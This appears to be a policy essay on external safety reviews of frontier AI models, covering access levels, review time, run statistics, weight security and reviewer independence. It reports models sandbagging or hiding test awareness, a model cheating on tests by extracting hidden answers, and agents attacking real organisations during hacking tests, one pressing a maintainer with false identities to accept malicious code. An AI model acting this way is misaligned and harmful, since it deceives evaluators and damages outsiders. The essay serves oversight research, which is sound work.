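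The o3 experiment is the best evidence because the researchers changed the model's apparent beliefs and its behaviour changed. But it measured what the model chose to do, whereas a dangerous-capability evaluation measures what a model can do. Awareness of being tested lowers that score only if the model also deliberately underperforms, or sandbags. Apollo itself found that GPT-5.5 often suspected a test and still answered correctly. The argument is therefore strongest for loss of control, which is the risk Apollo is writing about. For a test of laboratory knowledge, it depends on whether models sandbag.

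Anthropic has looked for sandbagging without using activations. According to *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the AI commentator thezvi, the company had another model grade 1,000 randomly sampled transcripts from its dangerous-capability evaluations of Opus 4.6 for sandbagging or refusals. Anthropic thought it unlikely that a model would sandbag without mentioning it in its reasoning. thezvi doubts that this will stay true as models improve. The later Mythos Preview figures give this doubt some support, since that model often seemed to recognise tests without writing that it had.

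White-box methods are still immature, however. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that external evaluators had not piloted white-box access on closed models, and that its successes had come from models with public weights. The results can also be hard to interpret. A probe may show that a model represented the idea of a test, but not whether the idea changed its answer. Steering may damage abilities unrelated to evaluation awareness, so a reviewer would have to check that the steered model still does well on harmless tasks.

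This is a good reason not to treat a clean reading of the activations as proof of safety, but it isn't a good reason to refuse access. A worrying reading would still be worth following up, and outsiders can't improve the methods without access to the models' internals. Apollo's parity rule seems the easiest of its requests to defend. If Anthropic cites a steering experiment as evidence about its model, someone outside the company should be able to repeat it.

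Apollo wants governments to define white-box access as part of the state of the art under the EU Code, while Charnock and colleagues place it beyond the state of the art. Apollo points out that the Code already lists activations, gradients and logits, where appropriate, as part of adequate access for a company's in-house evaluators.

### What the developer has to tell the reviewer

Information about a model can change how a reviewer interprets her results. If the developer removed virology papers from the training data, a low score on virology is more believable, but she should also test the model with a search tool that can find those papers. If the system prompt forbids the subject, a low score may show only that the model follows instructions.

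The developer's own test records are the most useful information for checking its claims, but reviewers don't get full transcripts until AL3. At AL1 the developer only states what its tests found, and at AL2 it describes its methods, so a reviewer at either level would miss the faulty scoring program from the earlier example. At AL3 she could use the transcripts to mark the answers again herself.

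Charnock and colleagues say that a developer doesn't have to give the same level of every kind of access. It could, for instance, offer deeper model access if it is reluctant to share information. They also warn that one kind of access does not replace another. A reviewer with the full training data could still miss a backdoor that white-box access would make easier to find.

Some reviewers have received more than a developer's assertions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic gave METR a version with five passages that it had removed from the public one, showed it a draft of an internal review of the report, and answered more than two dozen questions. This was good access for judging an argument, although the draft review and written answers still came from Anthropic, which was making the argument.

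### How long reviewers get

The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. Charnock and colleagues say that in one to three weeks evaluators can usually try basic prompts and existing tests and find obvious problems, but lack the time to design new tests, build a harness for the model or repeat failed runs. A longer review takes more of the developer's staff time and may delay a release. The developer may also keep changing the model in that time, so the version that evaluators received a month before release may differ from the one that customers get.

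Reviewers often get much less than 20 days. The terms in the table for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol come from METR's own summaries. The others come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that miclchen compiled with an AI model and only spot-checked, so anyone relying on an entry should look up the original source.

| Model | Reviewer | Time | Other terms |
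|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | METR | 10 business days | Access through an API, a programming interface |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | METR | Not published | API access to the final version and a "railfree" one; raw chain of thought; a guide to OpenAI's harness; answers to a risk questionnaire |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days | Two checkpoints from before release |
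| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | Not listed |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | CAISI | A one-week window | Not listed |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks | First access four weeks before release |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (February 2024) | Outside testing groups | "A number of weeks" | Black-box access to one checkpoint |

The list covers only reviews with a published duration, so these reviews may not be typical. It includes a longer review, in which OpenAI's outside red-teamers worked on GPT-4o for about two and a half months before its launch in 2024. Nobody has published how long each red-teamer had access.

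Apollo had a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take a significant amount of time to develop, and gave no formal assessment. Withholding an assessment served readers better than reporting that a rushed test had found no problems. A missing assessment can therefore mean that the reviewer had too little time, which readers could easily overlook.

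### What METR could learn about Opus 5.5

METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before Anthropic released it that September. METR tried to assess whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. Testers had API access for 10 business days, half the Code's norm, and used five tasks. One was a budget version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Another tested conceptual reasoning with a set of rated arguments. METR called the evaluation preliminary and drafted a summary, which Anthropic could edit before both published it.

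Tests like these give some evidence on the first question, because a model that does badly on long, difficult research tasks is unlikely to transform a laboratory. They can't answer the second, because how much AI had already sped up Anthropic's work depends on what its staff did over many months, which no number of queries to the finished model would reveal. METR also said that it had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and that it did not try to assess the model's alignment in its summary.

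Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model says that the company's internal measures do not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development, and that external testing was consistent with this. That may well be accurate, but the external testing is weak support, because capability tests that don't measure the pace of research are consistent with many different paces.

METR later studied the same subject with much deeper access. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes its report at length. Over several months, METR staff held about 15 interviews and saw scores for unreleased models, figures on computing use and internal surveys. They estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. They thought AI probably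 accounted for most of the acceleration.

This doesn't directly contradict the system card, which covered a slightly earlier period and only the acceleration caused by AI. But METR's Ajeya Cotra read the report as suggesting that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". This evidence came from the company's records and staff, so more days with the API could not have produced it. Even with this access, METR's view of what might slow further progress changed several times as it received more detailed information.

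OpenAI's terms for GPT-5.6 Sol let METR see more of the model, but the evaluation did not produce a reliable score. METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. When METR excluded the cheating attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

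METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded, from other test scores that OpenAI had shared and from the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that the model would not fully automate AI research. That judgment seems reasonable, but it relied partly on the developer's numbers. METR also worried that future models might learn to evade the company's monitoring, and said that a traditional test before release can't rule this out, because checking would require deep access to internal systems. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

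### How many failed runs are enough

The earlier example of a model that succeeds in 2% of attempts took the success rate as known. In practice a reviewer has only her results, say 30 failures in 30 runs, and has to work out which success rates would make them surprising. If the model succeeds with probability p on each independent run, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the success rate:

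p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The bound is 9.5% for 30 runs and about 1% for 300 runs. It is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs, so a bound ten times lower takes about ten times as many runs.

| Runs without a success | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance that an attacker with 20 attempts succeeds at least once, at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 86% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 45% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 18% |

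A model could therefore produce thirty clean runs and still probably help an attacker who keeps trying. The true rate could be far below the bound, but the reviewer has no evidence of that yet.

Long tasks limit how many runs a reviewer can complete. If each run takes eight hours and she can do only one at a time, a window of 10 business days allows 36 runs, provided they continue day and night and through the weekend. To finish 300, she would need nine running at once. An agreement on access should therefore cover query limits and computing budget as well as dates.

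Log-probabilities can save some of this work. Suppose a test has one short correct answer, and the model would give it 0.2% of the time. A reviewer who can only sample answers needs about 1,500 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With log-probabilities, she can calculate the chance of that answer directly. This works less well when the model reasons at length first, because the chance then depends on the reasoning. It is also little use for an agent that could complete a task in thousands of ways.

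The upper bound applies only to the elicitation the reviewer used. Suppose a model completes a cyberattack in 40% of runs when its harness keeps good notes, and in 0.1% when the harness loses them. A reviewer with the poor harness has a 74% chance of seeing no successes in 300 runs. If she sees none, she would report an upper bound of 1%. That bound is correct for her harness, but an attacker with the better one would succeed 40 times as often as it allows. Another 3,000 runs with the poor harness would make her figure more precise, but it still wouldn't show how often the model succeeds with a better harness.

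Even developers, who have full access to their own models, can get elicitation wrong. According to thezvi, Anthropic under-elicited Opus 4.6 in one test of whether it could subvert oversight, badly enough to undermine the company's confidence in the result.

It makes sense to try different tools, prompts and budgets in the early runs, then run the strongest setup many times. The tasks should vary too. A reviewer can infer little about one task from 300 failures on another, and a model with a low average success rate across many tasks may still complete one of them nearly every time. She might report that a helpful-only model, with the tools and budget she lists, failed a particular task in all 300 runs, so its success rate on that task is unlikely to be above about 1% with that setup.

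## Protecting weights and hazardous knowledge during a review

Developers' strongest objection to deep access is that each outsider who gets it increases the risk of a leak. A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copy. A competitor could use leaked training methods. A review that finds a model can help with weapons also leaves a written record of that help.

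The risk a reviewer adds depends partly on who already has access. If 500 employees can open a set of files, admitting six reviewers raises the number of people who could leak them by about 1%. But the reviewers may also work for a second organisation with its own laptops, passwords and clients, and an attacker can target whichever organisation is less secure. The added risk therefore depends heavily on what the reviewers hold and whether it is on their machines or the developer's.

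### Which access creates which risk

In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) examined the objection for each type of access. They wrote for a taskforce at RUSI, a British defence think tank, and drew on 39 experts, including evaluators and staff from AI companies. Google supported the project.

In their ratings, "high" means an attack would be significantly harder without this access. "Medium" means the access helps noticeably, and "low" means it helps only indirectly. A dash means the risk does not apply. Reconstruction is learning enough about a company's methods to build a similar model, and lingering access is access that outlasts the review.

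| Access to | Theft of the model | Reconstruction | Tampering | Safeguard bypass | Use for real harm | Accidental exposure | Stolen logins | Lingering access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Internals, read only | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Internals, with changes | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
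| Configuration | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Tools and test environment | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

These ratings do not show how likely an attack is. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative and say some of the threats are hypothetical. Their closest example of a leak through outside access dates from February 2023, when Meta gave approved researchers the full weights of its LLaMA model, which then ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. Researchers who only query a model on the company's servers could not leak it this way, because they never receive the weights.

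The objection is weakest for evaluation data. These records contain no weights, and a reviewer needs them to find a fault like the scoring bug. Hurel and colleagues place them among the two least risky types overall. Their only "high" rating for this type is for accidental exposure, which is a reason to control where the reviewer reads the transcripts. Charnock and colleagues nevertheless reserve full transcripts for AL3.

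Changing a model's internals is the riskiest type of access, but its row covers both fine-tuning through an interface and unrestricted changes to the weights. Tampering harms the public only if the altered model reaches them. If the company lets the reviewer fine-tune a separate copy on its own servers and then deletes it, the main remaining danger is that someone else gains access to the copy before it is deleted. The read-only row has a similar problem because it combines viewing activations with viewing weights, and only the weights allow an exact copy.

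Ordinary queries also carry some risk. Someone can use a model's answers to train another model to imitate it, and a reviewer who finds a way past the safeguards leaves with the method in her notes.

### Keeping the weights on the company's machines

Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, prefer on-site reviews because the company keeps full control of its systems. They think a general system of such visits is unfeasible for now, since governments may regard foreign inspectors as spies, but they support voluntary visits. Working on-site makes reviewers somewhat less independent. They may need permission to install their own tools, and colleagues elsewhere can't easily check their work.

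A remote interface returns only results, and the company can limit how fast data leaves its servers. At a limit of 100 kilobytes a second, copying one terabyte of weights would take about 116 days, while copying a long transcript of 400 kilobytes would take four seconds.

Activations take up much more space than text. A model with 100 layers and 10,000 numbers per layer, at two bytes each, produces two megabytes for every token. At the same speed, the activations for 100,000 tokens would take 23 days to download. The reviewer would have to send her analysis code to the company's servers and take back only the results, such as a probe's score for each answer. She couldn't browse the raw data for something she didn't expect, and the company would have to check that her code doesn't copy the weights out.

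A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer that hides code and data even from the machine's operator. It could keep the reviewer's questions from the company and the company's weights from the reviewer. In 2025 Tlaie and Farrell considered enclaves the most promising way to protect the questions and weights, but did not know whether enclaves could handle models with billions of parameters. Trials by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) have so far used only small models. Enclaves also make faults harder to find, because the reviewer can't look inside when a test breaks. Computing directly on encrypted data would also protect both sides, but Tlaie and Farrell judged it far from ready for large language models.

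Another technique, differential privacy, adds random noise to results so that nobody can infer individual details from them. It works better for measuring averages than for detecting rare dangers. If the noise typically shifts a count by three successes per 100 runs, the reviewer can't distinguish a model that succeeds twice from one that never does.

Logs of the reviewer's actions help the developer investigate a leak and help the reviewer show that she didn't cause it. But the developer could also use the logs to learn which weaknesses she is looking for and fix only those. To reduce this risk, the two sides can agree that a separate security team will hold the logs and open them only after an alarm.

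All these measures rely on the company protecting its weights from everyone else. *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, proposes 262 controls against organised criminals and insiders and describes them as feasible within six to 12 months. A developer that refuses to give reviewers an interface for fear of theft should be able to say how many of these controls it already has.

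### Protecting what reviewers know

Protecting hazardous knowledge depends on choosing trustworthy reviewers, limiting what each of them sees, and controlling their notes, because a reviewer who reads a dangerous protocol inside an enclave can still remember it after leaving.

In February 2026, METR published its rules for protecting sensitive information, which it sorts into six levels, from public to internally siloed. When a developer gives it an unreleased model, METR assigns an animal codename such as "playful-panda", and staff use the name even with colleagues who know which model it is. Only researchers on that evaluation can generate or see the model's outputs. They work in a secret copy of METR's code so that changes made for one model don't reveal anything to the rest of the staff.

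METR checks backgrounds and references before hiring, and trains new staff with mock questioning. Its rules also cover some leaks that are easy to miss. For example, a meeting-room display can show a calendar entry, and telling someone that METR does not have access to one model helps them work out which models it does have. Staff log slips and near misses and review them afterwards.

METR staff can reach most services only from approved devices, and automated rules search the logs for signs of a compromised account. METR also holds a SOC 2 Type I certificate, for which an outside auditor examined the design of its controls at one point in time. The certificate does not show that the controls worked over the following months.

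Secrecy makes scientific mistakes harder to catch because fewer people can see the outputs. METR also has rules against staff using non-public information to comment on AI companies, so a researcher who has seen something worrying must rely on METR's official channels to make it known.

Weapons-relevant results need even tighter limits. To check the scoring program, two vetted biologists could read a few dozen marked answers on a company computer and take away only the corrected marks. Hurel and colleagues recommend that reviewers report dangerous capabilities to the developer within an agreed number of hours, and that logins expire automatically when the review ends.

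### Tests that reached real systems

A review can also do harm without any leak, because evaluators give capable models difficult tasks with some safeguards off. Hurel and colleagues focused on risks that people cause and largely left out misbehaviour by the model. They marked both real harm and accidental exposure as not applicable to tools and test environments. Two months after they published this, harm occurred in test environments.

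After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. All six involved test environments belonging to Irregular, an outside company that tests models' hacking abilities. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left it open.

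In four runs, a model attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. One model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but the model in the four database runs carried on even though it also recognised that its target was real.

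OpenAI found a similar case in its own tests with Irregular, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), and the AI Incident Database lists one involving a Meta model. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces its customers' disclosures to one evaluation scenario, whereas Anthropic says its three incidents involved three different ones. An external reviewer can evidently need checking as much as a developer does, and a critic told The Record that nothing in Irregular's account was "falsifiable by an outside reader".

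The earliest incident dates from April, and Rep. Casar's office complained in a letter to Anthropic that it had gone undetected for roughly three months. Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Ordinary security monitors are little help because they also flag most of the attacks the test is supposed to include.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models in July 2026. AISI had deliberately left internet access open to match what a human attacker could use. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used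 false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. It found no real-world harm from the behaviour, though it says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm. Mythos 5's rate of about one run in five is weak evidence of how often the behaviour would occur in ordinary use, partly because a faulty prompt had led some agents to believe the task had no permitted solution. AISI also can't yet say when the agents understood that their actions were real.

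These faults also damage the measurements. A model that spends its run attacking the wrong website may score zero on a task it could have completed. One of AISI's agents left public messages that later agents found and used, so those runs were not independent. The usual calculation of an upper bound on the success rate requires independent runs.

### New test conditions and their cost

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and, more briefly, its own. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced that outside tests had resumed, and listed what it now asks of organisations that test such models with reduced cyber safeguards:

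- The test runs in a sealed environment that connects only to the model, and the tester verifies this before each evaluation. Anthropic considers exceptions for internet access case by case.
- Before starting, the tester has the model look for weaknesses in the environment, under close supervision, and confirms that the task has a solution.
- The prompt states which targets and actions are allowed, and phrases limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" remains valid if somebody has left a connection open, while "you do not have internet access" becomes false.
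- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends any run that goes out of bounds.

AISI is making similar changes and now requires a specific justification for internet access. In October, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices include restricting agents to approved network destinations and starting a test only when the organisation's leadership accepts the risk.

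These conditions are sensible, but they can hide capabilities. Irregular argues that attackers use the internet, so a test without internet access is less realistic. A real attacker also wouldn't tell the model to stay within bounds. A monitor also stops some runs before they finish. If five runs in 100 succeed and the monitor stops another 20, the success rate without the monitor could be from 5% to 25%. A reviewer who counts those 20 as failures would report 5%, the lowest possible figure.

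Irregular says it typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, so a long check of the environment could use up much of that time unless the developer allows extra days for it.

Faults in a test configuration can be discovered months after a run. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* proposes that clients be able to find out whether their runs used a configuration that later proved faulty. This requires the tester to record the configuration of every run. Readers of a published review also need to be told about the fault, because they may still be relying on the score.

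### What developers can secure today

| Access | Secure today? | Main condition or dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Queries, including to a helpful-only model | Yes | Named users, logged sessions and logins that expire |
| Test records and transcripts | Yes | Vetted specialists read hazardous answers on company machines |
| Fine-tuning | Yes, on a separate copy | The copy stays on the company's servers, and the company deletes it afterwards |
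| Activations and gradients | Yes on company machines; remote access is less proven | How much raw data may leave |
| Training data and model architecture | Disputed | A reviewer can remember what a competitor would want to know |
| A copy of the weights on the reviewer's machines | Disputed | The company can't recall a leaked copy, and reviewers rarely need one |
| Open internet during hacking tests | Disputed | Realism against possible harm to outsiders |

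"Secure" here means that the company can bring the risk from a review close to the risk it already accepts from its own staff. This standard doesn't require protection against the most capable state hackers, who might attack the company directly.

Better hardware won't settle the dispute over access to training data and architecture, because the concern is what reviewers learn. Even the METR evaluators with employee-level access at Anthropic do not normally see architecture details. In hacking tests, AISI originally opened the internet so that agents could download tools, and a list of approved sites or local copies of the necessary software would serve that purpose. Neither would show what a model could do with the whole internet, but running that test would put people at risk who have not agreed to take part.

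*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* recommends that security concerns not impede safety-critical evaluation, but the two will sometimes conflict. A developer that refuses access on security grounds should name the specific risk and offer the closest safe substitute. For instance, if it won't show a reviewer the training data, it could run her search terms on the data and return the number of matches. She could then check whether particular virology papers were still in the data, but would miss any she hadn't thought to search for.

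## Agreeing who selects, pays and publishes

A reviewer can have all the access she needs and still be unable to report what she finds. Her contract may let the developer block publication, or she may need the developer's goodwill to get her next job. The table lists the main terms of a review agreement, roughly in the order the two sides negotiate them.

| Term | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
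| Selection | The developer picks the organisation and approves each team member | An outside body picks, and the developer can object only on listed grounds, such as security |
| Scope | The developer sets the question and lists what the reviewer may see | The reviewer sets the question and can widen it as evidence turns up |
| Payment | The developer pays, and decides after each review whether to hire the reviewer again | Donors, a pooled fund or a government pays |
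| Other business | The two may have any other dealings, without telling readers | The two have no other significant business |
| Staff | The developer chooses who speaks to the reviewer | The reviewer can speak to anyone in private, and the developer can't punish them for it |
| Text | The developer approves the whole report | The reviewer decides what to publish, and the developer can remove only listed kinds of secret |
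| Disagreement | The developer has the last word | The reviewer can publish after a deadline, and an arbiter rules on disputed removals |

### Choosing the reviewer

Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, and Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites experts who see this as a problem for independence. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of the assessors' teams. The article discloses that the magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.

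thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* criticises the agreements but calls all four assessors good picks. The greater danger comes later, because a developer can stop inviting reviewers who annoy it and readers are unlikely to notice. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

Developers have good reasons to check who enters their offices. As a compromise, the developer could choose from a list of qualified reviewers that someone else draws up, then commit to the choice for two years. The developer could end the agreement early over a security breach, but not over a finding.

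### Setting the scope

In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match Anthropic's offer to give embedded evaluators employee-level access, but the November agreements are narrower. The table draws on terms reported by thezvi and Mother Jones. Reinforcement learning is training that rewards a model for successful behaviour.

| Assessor | Subject | Length | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|---|
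| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect it | Four months, with a team of six | Two public reports; OpenAI picks the staff Apollo may speak to |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not stated | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | No public results about internal-only models |
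| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Not stated | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some |

METR can design its own searches and experiments using saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records, but only within a run that the agreement specifies. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this is "less expansive" than METR's proposal for a broad survey of misaligned behaviour. The two have also agreed in principle on a wider test of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not yet settled its scope.

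In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR says it would like to analyse internal incidents at any developer, find out whether the company's agents could get away with serious harm, and estimate how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Mother Jones quotes METR as wanting, for independent experiments, access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

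OpenAI describes its agreements as a first phase. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that assessors will get some of the same resources as its own researchers, including source code and training data. That access could be enough to answer the chosen questions. But thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. They all deal with alignment and safeguards, so they will also reveal little about whether OpenAI's tests for biological or cyber capabilities are sound.

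A narrow review can still be valuable if its conclusions stay within its scope. If METR finds nothing serious in one training run, OpenAI can't treat that as evidence about other runs.

Exceptions can narrow the scope further. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection", and a developer could describe most of what it knows about its models as intellectual property. The contract should require the developer to identify each item it withholds and explain why, so that the reviewer can list the gaps in the report. Apollo plans to publish the questions it could not assess.

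### Paying for the work

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in credits for using its models, and says that payment never depends on the results. This removes the most direct incentive to report favourably, but a reviewer may still worry about getting the next contract. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in an interview with CNBC (2026) whether an auditor's business would "dry up" after an unfavourable report.

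METR avoids this problem by taking no money from AI companies and refusing donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. Donors can support this work on a fairly large scale. According to CNBC, METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. But even METR relies on free model access, so a contract should fix the computing budget at the start to prevent the developer from cutting it when the tests begin to find problems.

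Anthropic's first announced embedded evaluator is Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, and Anthropic has chosen to pay it directly. Anthropic justified the payment by the importance and urgency of the work, but said that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. Until such funding exists, a developer can reduce the pressure on the reviewer by committing the whole fee in advance and publishing the amount and the share of the reviewer's income it represents. For a firm the size of Accenture, though, the fee may matter less than the other business it does with the developer.

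### Other business between the two

Faculty is evaluating a business partner of its parent company, Accenture. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, Tom's Guide reports. Each also expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

In September 2026 a group of evaluators published an open letter setting out minimum conditions for their work. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton. It calls for evaluators to have control over their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. It also says that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the labs they assess, a condition Accenture does not appear to meet.

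Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, told Reuters that "independence and transparency are critical". He may well run a rigorous review, and there is no evidence that Faculty has softened a finding. But when a business partner writes a mild report, readers can't tell whether the model is safe or the reviewer was protecting the partnership. A developer that uses a business partner, perhaps because few others have the skills, should at least have an unconnected reviewer repeat part of the work.

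Possible future deals can create similar conflicts. thezvi cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but reviewers should still disclose takeover talks, investments and job offers as well as existing contracts.

Developers worry about a different conflict of interest, that a reviewer may also work for their rivals. One measure under discussion in October would stop evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. This restriction is reasonable for an individual who has read secret training methods. If a developer applied it to a whole reviewing organisation, that organisation would have only one client and would find it harder to challenge that client.

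### Who may speak to the reviewer

Staff often know things that nobody recorded, such as why someone dropped a test. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage risk, it read unredacted documents and interviewed key employees. The terms METR proposed to developers on 14 October 2026 include private staff interviews, according to Reuters.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is weaker. OpenAI selects the staff Apollo talks to, and Apollo can't publish information from those conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

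This rule makes some sense, because an employee may be mistaken, but its effect depends on what else the reviewer can see. Suppose an engineer tells her that the index of test runs leaves out a week. If she has access to the computing logs, she can check this herself and publish it, but otherwise she has to ask the company to confirm its own omission.

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees. A spokesperson said they had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, told CNBC they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it remained committed to embedding external assessors. thezvi describes all three as safety researchers who were closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack.

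The public statements don't show who is right. Either way, employees could become afraid to talk if they can't tell which conversations the company allows. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to third parties. He has an interest in the dispute, but it would be surprising if the dismissals hadn't made some employees afraid to talk.

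Staff who talk to a reviewer need several protections:

- Before the review starts, the developer tells them in writing who the reviewers are and which few subjects are off limits. They may discuss everything else without asking a manager.
- They can reach the reviewer through a channel that the company doesn't monitor, and the reviewer doesn't pass on their names.
- If someone reveals a secret to an authorised reviewer by honest mistake, the reviewer protects it and the company doesn't discipline them.
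- Someone outside the company examines any dismissal or demotion that an employee links to the review, and can order a remedy.
- The protection continues after they leave, and covers their shares as well as their jobs.

Anonymity alone isn't enough, because if only three people knew about an abandoned test, their manager can probably guess who mentioned it. Shares matter because they can make up much of an employee's wealth. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*, in May 2024 OpenAI removed clauses that had required employees to stay silent and had let it revoke stock options already granted.

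Reuters reports a proposal to have lab employees watch embedded teams as they work to prevent leaks, which would undermine most of these protections. An observer is tolerable while a reviewer reads secret documents, but having one in an interview would make a private conversation impossible.

### Who approves the text

In November 2025 OpenAI published sample clauses from its agreements with outside assessors. The assessor must submit any publication to OpenAI for written approval. Confidential information includes the outputs of any model version that OpenAI hasn't released by the proposed publication date, and any work the assessor produced using that version. This matters most for helpful-only models, which developers don't normally release. Results from testing one could stay confidential long after the public version is released.

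Another sample clause ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then the finding will probably be too old to affect any decision. The clauses also make the agreement's terms confidential, so a reviewer might need permission to tell readers what she had signed.

Developers have let reviewers publish more than such clauses require, including criticism. Lucas Sato of METR listed what its report on GPT-5 had left out: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He said none of this affected the conclusions. In May 2026 METR published its view that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support the conclusion that the risk was very low.

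The terms still vary between reviews. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had required review and approval of its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. Lawyers can check a text for secrets, but it's hard to see why a communications team should approve a safety finding. For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, but METR approved the final text. The four companies in METR's early 2026 pilot had no right to approve its industry-wide report, and METR called this a meaningful improvement.

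Publication rights became harder to agree on because embedded evaluators will see far more secrets. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish.

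Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to have confidential information removed, not to approve full texts, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions. The account of the talks relies on unnamed sources, but Reuters also saw a contract that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

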